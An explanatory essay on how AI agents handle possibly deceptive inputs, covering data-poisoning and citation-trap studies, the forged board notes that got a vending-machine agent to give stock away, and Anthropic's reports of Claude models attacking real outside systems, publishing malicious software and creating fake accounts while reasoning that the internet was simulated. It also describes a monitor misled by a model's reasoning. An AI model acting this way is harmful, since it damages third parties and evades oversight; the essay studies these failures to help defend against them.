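| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| Overall | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

One false passage in ten caused most of the damage, so the agents evidently didn't follow the majority. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control most of what an agent reads.

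The drift rate was highest, at 54.8%, when the false passages read like neutral news-agency reports. It was 42.4% for formal text with citations and statistics, and 36.9% for informal rumors. An agent that looks for a pushy or boastful tone will therefore miss the lies that are more likely to mislead it.

The researchers also compared claims that differed only in how confident they sounded, such as "results suggest" and "results prove". Agents rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was cautious and 6.8% when it was confident. The wording made little difference on false claims, which agents got wrong 43.1% of the time when it was cautious and 45.7% when it was confident. An attacker could use this to discredit a true report by making it sound tentative. The evidence is thin, though, because the whole difference on true claims came from Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3. The percentages fit a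 sample of about 15 true claims per model, so each of those two rejected roughly three more claims when the wording was cautious.

The study, which covered more than 11,000 runs, also tested an attack that wastes an agent's time. Agents reviewing scientific literature came across invented papers that cited one another in a circle. They entered these traps in 59.1% of runs and then used over half of their lookups on papers that didn't exist. How well an agent resisted false passages barely predicted how well it avoided the traps.

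These models date from 2024, so Zhan and colleagues repeated parts of the study with five newer ones, using up to 100 runs per model for each attack. With half of the passages false, the average drift rate was 42.5%, ranging from 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with GPT-5.2 at 39.1%. The newer models entered the traps in 72.7% of runs. These five models are older than Fable 5.1 and Astra, and the tasks differ from Gray Swan's, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that agents have become much better at refusing planted instructions than at judging planted claims.

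The experiment was harder than most real work in one respect, because the agents had no source outside the corrupted tool. Often the best they could have done was decline to give a verdict. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes noticed, while reviewing the literature, that a famous paper it expected to find was missing, and relied on its prior knowledge instead. An agent can check a tool deliberately by searching for a known item and seeing whether the tool returns it. A failed check shows that something is wrong with the tool, but a passed check is less informative because an attacker may have altered only the results that matter.

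### The forged board meeting

In late 2025, Anthropic and a startup called Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom to see what happens when an agent has money and human colleagues. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes how Claudius ordered stock and set prices while nearly 70 journalists haggled with it in a workplace chat. One of them, Rob Barry, invented a company rule and told Claudius that it had to stop charging to comply, so Claudius cut every price to zero.

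The operators then installed a newer version, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. The two agents refused requests for discounts until a reporter, Katherine Long, produced two forged documents. One described the business as a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. The other was a fake record of a board meeting suspending Seymour's approval powers and halting all for-profit sales.

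Claudius judged this correctly at first. It told Seymour that the notes appeared to be fabricated and that someone was trying to usurp his authority. Seymour replied that Long should get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting, and that Claudius should accept no orders based on the notes until then. But after the two agents discussed it further, Seymour eventually accepted the board's decision, and everything in the machine was free again.

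Seymour abandoned a sensible rule, and the check he chose instead was weak. The four colleagues belonged to the same newsroom, where people, apparently including Barry, were competing to outwit the machine. If any of the four had joined in the joke, the agents would have received false confirmation.

An agent could have asked Anthropic and Andon Labs, which the forgers didn't control, whether anyone had removed Seymour. They would have known, because they had put him in charge, and the agent could have used a channel that the journalists couldn't write to. A denial would have shown that the notes were false and that Long had no right to give orders. Delaware's public register of companies could also have shown whether the corporation existed, but this would have been a weaker check, because almost anyone can register a company.

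The two agents gained no evidence by talking to each other, since the forged documents were their only source. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have failed because its context had filled up, which made it easier to lose track of its goals and rules. If so, recording an unresolved suspicion in a separate file, along with the check that would settle it, would help because a long conversation couldn't push it out. The Wall Street Journal notes that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic's customers use. The episode is one example of how such a deception can work, and we can't estimate from it how often one would succeed.

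### Checks and their limits

*Provenance* is where an observation came from and how it reached the agent. It helps the agent work out who could have written the observation. Only a few clerks can make entries in a company's ledger, but almost anyone can write a product review, even on a reputable shop's website. Zhan and colleagues judge that tampering is easiest when an agent chooses outside tools by their descriptions or searches a collection to which users can contribute. They consider it harder in ordinary web search and harder still when an agent has a closed set of tools. Provenance shows who could have deceived the agent, but not whether anyone did. Provenance is also easy to lose. If the agent copies a claim from an email into its notes without the source, the claim will later look like something the agent established itself.

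A *digital signature* lets the agent check that the holder of a secret key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the message is true. A valid signature on the forged board notes would have proved only that Long, or whoever held the key, had signed them. A thief who takes over a supplier's computer may be able to sign invoices as the supplier. The agent also needs to get the matching public key from somewhere other than the suspicious message, since a forger can supply a signature and a key that match.

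Several sources are better than one only if they are independent. Suppose the agent thinks a reported change is as likely to be true as false, and that an honest source would report it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. One report raises the probability to 80%, and three independent reports raise it to 98%. If two of the three sources copied the third, the probability stays at 80%.

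Even a small chance that the reports share an author removes most of the benefit of having several. Suppose that, if the change is false, there is a 10% chance that one forger wrote all the reports. Three reports then raise the probability that the change is real only to 83%. Ten reports leave it at 52%, because ten honest sources would all report a real change only 11% of the time, barely more than the 10% chance of a forger. An agent should therefore look for reports that rest on separate evidence, such as a bank's own announcement and a regulator's order, before looking for more reports. This is harder than counting websites, and Schlichtkrull notes that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together.

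Asking who would gain if it acted on a message helps the agent decide how carefully to check it. A message that would move money or authority to its sender needs more scrutiny than one that would leave the sender worse off. But honest suppliers also gain when a customer pays them, so the sender's gain seldom distinguishes fraud from an ordinary request. The agent should also consider who would gain if it disbelieved the message. For example, a thief who has already diverted a supplier's payments to his own account would benefit if the agent dismissed the real supplier's correction as a scam.

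*Confirmation through a channel the sender doesn't control*, such as a call to a number the company already had, is usually the strongest of these checks. The agent should ask someone in a position to know, and ask an open question. A busy clerk may say yes to "Is your new account 4417?" without looking, but has to find the number to answer "Which account should we pay?" The check can still fail if the attacker works for the supplier or has taken over both channels. It also takes time and isn't worth doing for very small payments.

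### When real news looks like fraud

Fraudsters hurry their victims to keep them from checking, which is why advice on scams treats urgency as a warning sign. In the earlier invoice example, urgency pointed to fraud only because honest notices were seldom urgent. But in a real emergency, such as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, honest suppliers also have good reason to hurry, so an urgent notice is weaker evidence of fraud than in an ordinary week.

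Charity appeals after a disaster create the same difficulty. Schlichtkrull explains that people give most in the days immediately afterward, and they may expect an agent to act before well-sourced evidence is available online. In his experiment, the models relayed 189 of 190 fraudulent charity appeals, the worst result among the six subjects. An agent that rejected every appeal from a new disaster would have avoided the fraud but also turned away people in need.

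Other supposed signs of fraud have the same weakness. A true report can be shocking, come from an unfamiliar sender and include a request for a change in routine. It may also have no independent coverage in the first hours, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the report is false. Agents that give such signs too much weight have dismissed real events as fakes.

The agent can instead look for evidence that predates the emergency. A genuine relief organization will often have been on a charity register for years, with a website and donation page that the agent can find without using the link in the appeal. Schlichtkrull cites the US Federal Trade Commission's advice to find out who is behind a campaign and to search for its photographs to see whether they first appeared elsewhere. A new charity with original photographs could still be honest or fraudulent. If the user mainly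 wants to help quickly, the agent can suggest an established organization working on the same disaster, without having to settle whether the new one is real.

### False alarms from defences

A test of a defence has to include honest material as well as attacks. An agent that ignored everything it read would never follow a planted instruction, so a low rate of successful attacks doesn't show that a defence is good.

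Zhan and colleagues did this for two simple defences in a preliminary analysis. The first filters out text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. The second, spotlighting, instructs the agent to scrutinize what its tools return. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often agents completed their tasks when not under attack.

| Defence | False passages succeeded | Citation traps succeeded | Tasks completed on clean inputs |
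|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 48.5% | 83% |
| Perplexity filter | 22% | 0% | 48% |
| Spotlighting | 14% | 0% | 54% |
| Both | 16% | 0% | 58% |

Both defences stopped the traps, but they reduced the agents' ordinary usefulness by 25 to 35 percentage points because the agents began to reject legitimate results. False passages still succeeded in 14% to 22% of cases. The perplexity filter flagged every clean input at its default setting and 70% of them at the setting the researchers considered best.

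The filter performed badly because perplexity measures how surprising a text is, and surprise alone can't identify a cause. The filter can miss a fluent lie that contains no improbable words and flag an honest technical report that contains many. Telling an agent to be suspicious has a similar drawback, since the agent will doubt honest sources as well as dishonest ones unless it has a way to tell them apart.

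Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one document in a thousand contains a planted instruction, and a detector catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of clean documents. Of every 1,000 documents, it will flag about 11, and about ten of those will be clean. A flagged document has a 9% chance of containing an attack. That chance justifies looking up the supplier's old phone number, but an agent that reported every flagged supplier for fraud would usually be accusing an honest one.

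## When an agent takes the real world for a fake or a test

An agent on guard against deception can also reject true information. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's new model, Gemini 3, without its search tool, and it denied that the year was 2025. When he showed it proof of the date, it called the proof fabricated.

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Claude also doubted the news at first, but then searched the web and corrected itself.

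Two days later, researchers at Columbia asked ChatGPT the same question, and this time it searched and answered correctly. Its developer is unlikely to have retrained it in two days, so CJR attributes the first answer to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that something had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led the system to use less computing power on it. An agent should check a suspicious claim more carefully, not less, because without a check it can only rely on its old beliefs.

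Searching doesn't always remove the suspicion. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes the reasoning Gemini 3 Pro wrote while it searched. For a question about who led the US Department of War, the model found the right name but suspected that the news reports were satire, partly because they dated from 2026. For another question, it decided that the search results were simulated and that somebody was testing it, and it took the current date in its prompt as further evidence. The model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but wasted a lot of effort first.

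### Newness is not a sign of forgery

These models doubted news because it came from after their training. But a date after an agent's knowledge cutoff should not make the agent think a staged setting is more likely. Real settings almost always have such a date, because developers release models after their training data ends, while whoever builds a staged setting could choose an earlier one. Suppose an agent starts with a 10% probability that its setting is staged, and 60% of staged settings use a date after the cutoff. Seeing such a date should lower the probability to about 6%. If every staged setting used one, the probability would stay at about 10%.

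The absence of an event from a model's training data is evidence against the event only if the data covers that period. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024. It would have had good reason to doubt a claim that the United States captured Maduro in 2020, because its training data would have been full of the news if that had happened. But its training data could not include an event in January 2026, whether or not the event happened.

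Models may easily make this mistake because, as van Adrichem and colleagues found, writing the date in a prompt doesn't update everything a model has learned about time.

### Three models that reached the real internet

The same mistake is more dangerous when an agent can act on it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the real systems of three outside organizations during capture-the-flag tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated target and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its public models.

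Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

| Model | How it read the signs that its setting was real | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | As parts of an elaborate simulation | Continued until the session timed out |
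| An internal research model | At first as a sealed copy of the internet | Attacked outside systems, then stopped when it recognized a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | As signs of a real company that was part of the exercise | Continued until it lost access |

Mythos 5 planned to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public repository for Python programs. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated because it didn't recognize the organizations that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and because the systems gave the year as 2026.

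Neither the year nor the certificate issuer was good evidence that the environment was staged. A model working after its cutoff should expect an unfamiliar year, and it may come across a real certificate issuer that is new or that it doesn't remember. Mythos 5 never seriously reconsidered whether the environment was real. When security companies' automated scanners examined its software, it took them for scripted actors. It even looked for money to pay for a phone number, which an exercise would be unlikely to require.

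The research model did investigate whether what it saw was real. It had reached the public internet while looking for its assigned target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then ran tests and reasoned at length about them. One certificate exactly matched the genuine published version, which suggested the real internet, but one reply came back implausibly fast, which seemed to suggest a simulation. The model concluded that it was in a complete copy of the internet and that neighboring systems were targets meant for other competitors. It stopped only later, when it recognized the name of a real company.

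Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Unlike the other two models, it recognized that the company and its users were real, but it assumed they were part of the exercise because it could reach them from the exercise's network. It was wrong about its authority to attack, because a similar name and a working connection are not evidence that a company has agreed to be attacked.

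### From false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how reliably the models act as intended. It wrote that the models had been led to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three, the research model, had stopped on its own.

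A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a less charitable preliminary account. It said that the models might have interpreted new evidence in a way that let them keep their belief, and that they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

Anthropic published its full analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on September 9. It attributes the incidents to recklessness and *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. Anthropic also wrote that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude said it believed.

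Part of the case for bias comes from a comparison with fresh copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic showed them the same tool results one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probably real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described only three (1%) as real. It had attributed 72% to a simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

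Differences in setup explain part of this gap. The copies weren't given the prompt's false statement about internet access, and nobody had asked the original model to judge each result. An agent with a strong prior belief that it is in a simulation can reasonably doubt a single sign that the internet is real, but it shouldn't count that sign as evidence for the simulation. Enough such signs should overcome the prior. An agent that starts 99% sure it is in a simulation should be only 44% sure after seven independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. In practice it would need more signs, because those from one network aren't fully independent.

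The research model showed a smaller gap. Fresh copies judged 66% of the evidence from its testing period to be real, while the model itself had judged 31% to be real in its reasoning at the time. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model again concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic also edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points, with another Claude model simulating the tool results in longer reruns.

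| Model | Edit to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | It said more often that its target might be real, but took about as many actions outside its test environment |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that a system was on the public internet | It always abandoned its original route to publishing the software, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
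| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | It stopped in 0% of reruns, compared with 5.5% without the edit |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the setting was real | It stopped in 100% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the company's system forbidding access | It acted in 23% of reruns, mostly by just reading |
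| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It acted in 0% of reruns |

The first result for Mythos 5 is hard to reconcile with the July account. Adding signs of reality just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of reruns in which it said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns. If a false belief had been the main cause of these actions, weakening that belief should have made them rarer. The model abandoned its route only when given an unambiguous statement.

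The 5.5% figure for the research model also weakens the reassurance Anthropic found in July. The figure comes from rerunning the model for up to ten actions from the point where it originally stopped, so stopping there may have been largely luck. The model might still have stopped later, since even a small chance of stopping adds up over many separate decisions, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the decisions are independent enough for that.

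Having already started on a course of action also seems to have made Mythos 5 less likely to stop. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

Anthropic also examined what Mythos 5 believed less directly, by pausing the transcript at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the software, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% over the next 180 actions and to almost zero after the model's context was first compacted, then rose to about 40% after the second compaction. These jumps could be explained by the first summary recording the conclusion that the internet was simulated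 but leaving out the doubts, though Anthropic didn't test this.

The answers also depended on factors unrelated to the evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told its reply was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. After a question that made this figure awkward but gave it no new evidence, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less.

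Finally, Anthropic looked for signs of doubt in the model's internal activity. One tool turns this activity into short written explanations. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the explanations contained a signal that the environment was real, although the model hadn't written this. But the explanations can include invented details, and a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text the model was writing. Anthropic treats these findings as weak evidence, and they don't establish that the model secretly knew the environment was real.

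### How common the problem is

To see whether other models reason this way, Anthropic ran 12 simulated scenarios five times per model and had another model score the bias from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6, while several older models averaged more than 5. In one test, a model wrongly reasoned that the real year was 2025, so certificates dated 2026 had to be fake. Since some older models scored worse than Mythos 5, this measure alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so badly in July's worst incident.

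When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In about three-quarters of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it dealt with were bots or actors. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated.

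The percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the program running the test tried to provoke bad behavior. The environment was also simulated, so a model that noticed this was right. The test can still show what a model considers acceptable once it believes that nothing is real.

An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead the software that monitors it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

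These analyses come from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff to investigate all four incidents the company had found by September. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has already provided independent evidence about Mythos 5 by investigating a separate incident in its own testing.

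### Did the prompt mislead the models?

The models' mistake was understandable. They were wrongly told in their prompt that there was no internet connection, and designers of such exercises often add realistic details, so the models had some reason to suppose that any internet they found was part of the exercise. Training may have strengthened this assumption. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one whenever it is unsure will usually be right during training.

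Anthropic accepts that the setup contributed, and now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the agent finds a working connection, the instruction still applies, whereas a false claim leaves the agent to guess why the connection is there.

But the defence explains how the belief began better than why it lasted. Once Mythos 5 had found a working connection, which conflicted with its prompt, either the internet was simulated or the person who wrote the prompt had made an honest mistake. It was an honest mistake, like that of the bookkeeper who pastes in the wrong account number, but Mythos 5 kept returning to the idea of a simulation even as the evidence for a mistake grew. The prompt also can't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real.

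The British incident is a useful comparison because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), nobody had told the models to avoid using it, and AISI was at first unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

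*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then studied the model in simulated versions of the British test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. A model can therefore reason this way without being given a false statement about internet access, and a correct belief about the setting does not always stop it from attacking.

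### Ask what each explanation predicted

An agent that suspects a staged setting should work out what it would expect to see in a real setting and in a staged one before it looks at the evidence. Mythos 5 saw the evidence first and then imagined a simulation that could have produced it. Security companies routinely scan new software in public repositories, so their scanners were likely to appear on the real internet. An exercise designer could have scripted them, but an agent would have had little reason to predict that. If Mythos 5 had written down its expectations before publishing, it would have had to count the scanners as evidence that it was on the real internet.

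An agent can explain away any sign that it is in the real world by imagining a more elaborate simulation. If it keeps doing this, it ends up with a simulation that looks exactly like the real world, and only its priors can then separate the two explanations. A perfect copy of the internet, with working email providers, payment services and security companies, would take an enormous amount of work for a single exercise, so the agent should give it a much lower prior probability than a simple simulation with a few fictional companies or an honest mistake in the prompt.

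An agent that runs tests can still reach the wrong answer if it judges evidence for one explanation more leniently than evidence for the other. Anthropic asked the research model whether it had accepted signs of a simulation too easily and explained away signs of reality. In every reply, the model conceded at least some bias. This is weak evidence on its own, since the question was leading, but it is consistent with the results from the fresh copies. An agent can guard against this bias by recording, before each test, which explanation each result would support and how strongly.

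An agent could also borrow Anthropic's method and show a single result to a fresh copy of its model. The agent should include the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff, or the copy may make the same mistake about an unfamiliar year.

### Choose actions that are acceptable if the setting is real

An agent that can't tell whether its setting is real can still choose actions that would be acceptable if it were. In five places, Mythos 5 responded to a sign that its setting was real by noting that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, rather than asking whether the step was acceptable. It wasn't considering a harmful action at those moments, but an agent that asks only whether a step will work has no reason to stop when the step would hurt someone.

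In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent may attack the machine it was assigned, because the operator set it up for that purpose, but it may not publish malicious software in a public repository, where strangers might install it. This rule would also have stopped Opus 4.7, which correctly judged that its target was real but had no permission from the company.

The rule will sometimes make an agent fail a test it could have passed. Anthropic thinks publishing the package may have been the intended solution to Mythos 5's exercise. But missing a flag does far less harm than attacking a stranger's system, and the agent can report why it stopped.

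Operators can make stopping easier. In one set of reruns, Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending a task that a fault had made impossible, and promised not to penalize it for using the command when justified. The model used it in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was down. When the reruns started later, at the point where the model was debating whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns in only 40% of them. An exit therefore works best if the agent takes it as soon as the task fails, before it starts looking for another way to succeed.

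An agent also needs a working way to end the task. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. The model tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it gained access to an outside party's system, which it mistook for part of the exercise.

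The same rule applies to an agent that only answers questions. If Maduro's capture is real, an agent that tells a user it didn't happen misinforms them. The agent can instead say that the event would have happened after the model's training data ends, and then search for it, which is acceptable whether the news is true or false.

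## Choosing what to do before the cause is known

An agent may have made every practical check and still not know why an observation surprised it. It has to act anyway, and even leaving an invoice unpaid has consequences. It should consider both how likely each cause is and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the new account on a $50,000 invoice belongs to a thief. A real change of account is far more likely, but paying at once would lose $5,000 on average. Holding the payment for a day while someone calls the supplier would usually cost much less.

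The usual rule in decision theory is to choose the action with the lowest *expected cost*, which weights the action's cost under each cause by the probability of that cause:

expected cost of an action = sum over causes of P(cause | observation) × cost of the action under that cause

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule, and the costs from whoever would bear them.

### A worked case from a simulated oilfield

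*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) applies this rule to a problem much like the agent's. A digital twin is a computer model of real equipment. When an instrument's reading differs from the twin's, the instrument may be faulty, heat or dust may be distorting the reading, or someone may have tampered with the data.

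The study used only simulated data, from a simulation of four oil wells feeding a shared pipe. Fifteen instruments send pressure, temperature and flow readings through three gateways. Each episode lasts 72 hours, with a reading every ten minutes. Valves open and close and the weather varies in every episode, so a change alone doesn't indicate a problem. Faults usually affect one sensor, while heat and dust affect between two and eight. Most attacks alter several sensors on one gateway, but some alter a single sensor and closely resemble a fault. No method could reliably tell these single-sensor attacks from faults using the readings.

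The model of normal operation consists of twelve physical relations between readings. For example, the flow in the shared pipe should equal the total flow from the wells. The researchers fitted these relations to episodes with no faults, weather distortion or attacks. They then measured how far later readings departed from the relations, so a false flow reading could stand out even if it was plausible by itself.

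A classifier built from many small decision trees used these departures, along with signs such as a link to the weather, to assign probabilities to normal operation, fault, weather and attack. It raised an alarm if the probability of something abnormal stayed above a threshold in two successive six-hour windows, which started an hour apart. The researchers set the threshold to allow one false alarm every 20 days.

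The operator can respond to an alarm in five ways: ignore it, repair the instrument (maintenance), correct for the weather (compensation), treat the alarm as an attack (escalation), or ask an analyst to find the cause (review). The table gives the study's costs, in arbitrary units, with an invented set of probabilities.

| True cause | Probability | Ignore | Maintain | Compensate | Escalate | Review |
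|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Fault | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Weather | 0.1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Attack | 0.3 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 6 |
| **Expected cost** | | **23.6** | **16.3** | **16.8** | **5.8** | **3.9** |

The expected loss from maintenance is 0.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 50 = 16.3, four times that from review. A fault is the most probable cause, and maintenance is the right response to a fault, but the 30% chance of an attack contributes 15 of the 16.3.

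A small probability of an attack can rule out maintenance. If the only possible causes were a fault and an attack, maintenance would be the best choice only while the probability of an attack was below about 4%. Review would be best from there to about 56%, and escalation above that. An operator who was 90% sure of a fault should therefore still ask for a review.

### What the simulation showed

The system detected every attack in the main test, after a median of 1.7 hours. At the alarm, it gave the right cause for only 42% of attacks, because the early evidence often resembled a fault. Six hours later, it gave the right cause for 73%. It took longer to detect faults, a median of 7.3 hours, but at the alarm it gave the right cause for 74% of the faults it detected.

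The researchers compared the average loss under several policies. For the first column of results, they weighted the four causes equally. For the second, they assumed that 88% of episodes are normal, 5% involve faults, 5% weather and 2% attacks.

| Policy | Cost with equal weights | Cost with rare attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Send every alarm to maintenance | 14.12 | 1.85 |
| Act on the most probable cause | 8.80 | 1.34 |
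| Escalate every alarm | 4.28 | 1.59 |
| Minimize expected cost, without review | 3.74 | 0.95 |
| Minimize expected cost, with review | 3.18 | 0.81 |
| The same, deciding six hours after the alarm | 2.56 | 0.74 |

With equal weights, acting on the most probable cause led to about twice the loss of escalating every alarm, because it treated 58% of attacks as harmless. When attacks were rare, it did better than escalating everything but worse than minimizing expected loss. Minimizing expected loss can work well with an uncertain classifier if the classifier's probabilities are fairly well calibrated, as they were here (expected calibration error between 0.021 and 0.064). *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) likewise concludes that agents need calibrated priors to decide when to explore further.

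Aljumaily and colleagues chose illustrative costs rather than obtaining them from operators, so they repeated the comparison with 144 combinations of costs, attack rates and review quality. Some form of the expected-cost rule was cheapest in every combination, though sometimes only slightly. This supports the rule within the simulation, but it doesn't show how much a real oilfield would save.

An attacker who knew the model could largely avoid identification by altering seven sensors together so that the physical relations still nearly held. The system detected 45% of these attacks, compared with about 8% expected by chance, but identified only 2% as attacks. The method resembles the fault-mimicking attack that Roy and Dey described. An expected-cost calculation can't protect an operator if the attacker has made the probability of an attack look negligible.

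The system also failed when the researchers moved it unchanged to a new simulated site with different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments. It raised 0.55 false alarms a day, eleven times the target, and classified every alarm as an attack. Its macro-F1, the average of its scores for each cause, was 0.15 out of a possible 1. The researchers then refitted the model of normal operation to 60 normal episodes from the new site, without retraining the classifier, and the macro-F1 rose to 0.83. Refitting would probably be harder in a real oilfield, because all the simulated sites obeyed the same kinds of physical relations.

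An agent that moves to a new company could make the same mistake. If it judges invoices by what was normal at the old company, ordinary ones may look suspicious. It should learn what is normal at the new company before it treats differences as evidence of fraud.

### Telling faults from attacks

Industrial engineers have long had to distinguish accidental faults from attacks. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, interviewed 19 researchers and plant engineers, 18 of whom had no reliable way to do so. Operators who mistake a fault for an attack may shut the plant down for hours. If they mistake an attack for a fault, they often keep the plant running during the repair, which gives the attack time to continue.

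Ahmed and colleagues suggested two ways to tell faults from attacks but hadn't tested either. The first was to look for combinations of changes that a single fault wouldn't cause. If a valve at the inlet of a tank fails, the flow reading changes too, but a broken flow meter doesn't affect the valve. They also suggested that faults tend to be sudden and attacks more prolonged, but that difference would be unreliable in the oilfield simulator, which includes slow faults and sudden attacks.

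Comparing records from different points along a channel can provide better evidence. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that control small power sources such as solar panels. It compares an instrument's measurement, the network message that carried it and the control program's log. The same reasoning applies to an invoice.

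| Pattern in the power system | Likely cause | Similar pattern for an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement, message and log agree on an abnormal value | A fault at the source | The supplier's own copy, the email and the agent's notes all show the new account, so the invoice probably wasn't altered on the way |
| The message and log agree, but the measurement differs | Someone altered the data in transit | The supplier's copy shows the old account, but the email shows the new one |
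| The incoming values agree, but a later calculation goes wrong | Someone tampered with the program's memory | The email shows the right account, but the agent's notes don't, most likely through its own error |

In one case, the instrument measured about 1.16 million while the message and log both showed about 1.43 million, so the analysis correctly identified false data. In another, a real fault had occurred and an attacker had also slightly altered the message. The analysis allowed for only one cause, so it identified the attack but missed the fault. These are five case studies in total, so they don't establish how often the method would be right.

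An attack on the sewage system of Maroochy, Australia, in 2000 shows how an action can reveal the cause of a problem. CyOTE (2025), a US program that studies attacks on industrial equipment, describes how lost communications, false alarms and pump failures first looked like system faults. Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul* reports that staff ruled out every fault they could think of. Then one night, an engineer changing the pumping stations' settings found that each change was immediately reversed, which went on for about half an hour. A worn pump can't reverse an engineer's settings, so the staff realized that someone was interfering. The culprit was a former engineer for the contractor that had installed the system.

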